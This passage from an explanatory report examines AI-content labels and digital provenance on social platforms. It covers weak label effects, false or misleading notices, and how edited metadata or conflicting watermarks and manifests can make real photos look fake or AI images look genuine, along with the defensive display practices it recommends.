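The effect may be weaker on real platforms, where labels are easy to miss. The Dais' survey experiment *Human or AI* tested Canadian residents on a mock version of Facebook and found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. Only a full-screen label that covered the content until the user removed it significantly reduced exposure, and no platform used one. If people don't notice small labels, they probably don't notice their absence either. A more visible label would warn more people about AI content, but it might also make them trust unlabelled content too much.

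Checking tools could reduce this problem by reporting "no provenance information found", with a sentence explaining that this is common and doesn't show whether a file is genuine. Young and colleagues suggest that developers may want to display such a result later, if people grow more sceptical of unsigned media such as a bystander's video of an atrocity. There is little reason to wait, since the survey suggests that people already misread missing provenance information. The message belongs in checking tools and not on every post in a feed, where most people would soon ignore it.

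In its technology review *Digital Provenance*, the consultancy Rubinlake cites *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, by the US research organisation RAND, as a warning against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver. Rubinlake advises companies to decide in advance how they will display missing, stripped and invalid provenance data, and to write down what the data does and doesn't prove. Golaszewski and colleagues also warn that relying on C2PA too early may mislead people.

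### When a label is present but misleading

Notices can also be wrong. In the example with 10,000 posts, 80 of the 735 notices (about 11%) are on genuine posts. If only 2% of posts were AI-made, the same platform would put about 66 notices on AI posts and 98 on genuine ones, so most of its notices would be wrong. A platform that mainly carries genuine photos therefore needs a very low rate of false notices.

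A notice can also be technically correct but misleading. Meta once put "Made with AI" on photographs that people had only lightly retouched with AI tools, and later changed the wording. The CSCE's *Facebook's AI content label tells us almost nothing* objects that the current explanation relies on phrases such as "may have been" and that entirely AI-made content can still go unlabeled.

Young and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this confusion to discredit a real photo. A trivial edit with an AI tool produces an accurate record that the tool modified the picture. If a website reduces this record to a short AI notice, the whole photo looks fake. They propose showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the edited area, so readers can judge whether the change matters. For this to work on social media, platforms would have to preserve those details or let users download the full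 manifest.

The opposite error makes an AI picture look genuine. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed that an image can have both a valid manifest labelling it human-made and a watermark identifying it as AI-made. Both checks can succeed because neither uses the other's result. A program that reads only the manifest would report a human-made picture with a valid signature. Checking tools should therefore look for both kinds of label where they can, and report a conflict instead of choosing one answer.

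A false sign of authenticity may do more harm than a missing label because it gives people a reason to stop checking. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that watermarks and detectors may leave the public worse off for this reason.

California's rule requires large platforms to show users provenance data, which Young and colleagues warn may include unsigned Exif and IPTC fields. Someone could change the date on a genuine photo to present an old disaster as a current one, and the platform would show users the false date. Platforms can limit the damage by showing signed and unsigned information separately and saying that nobody has verified the unsigned fields.
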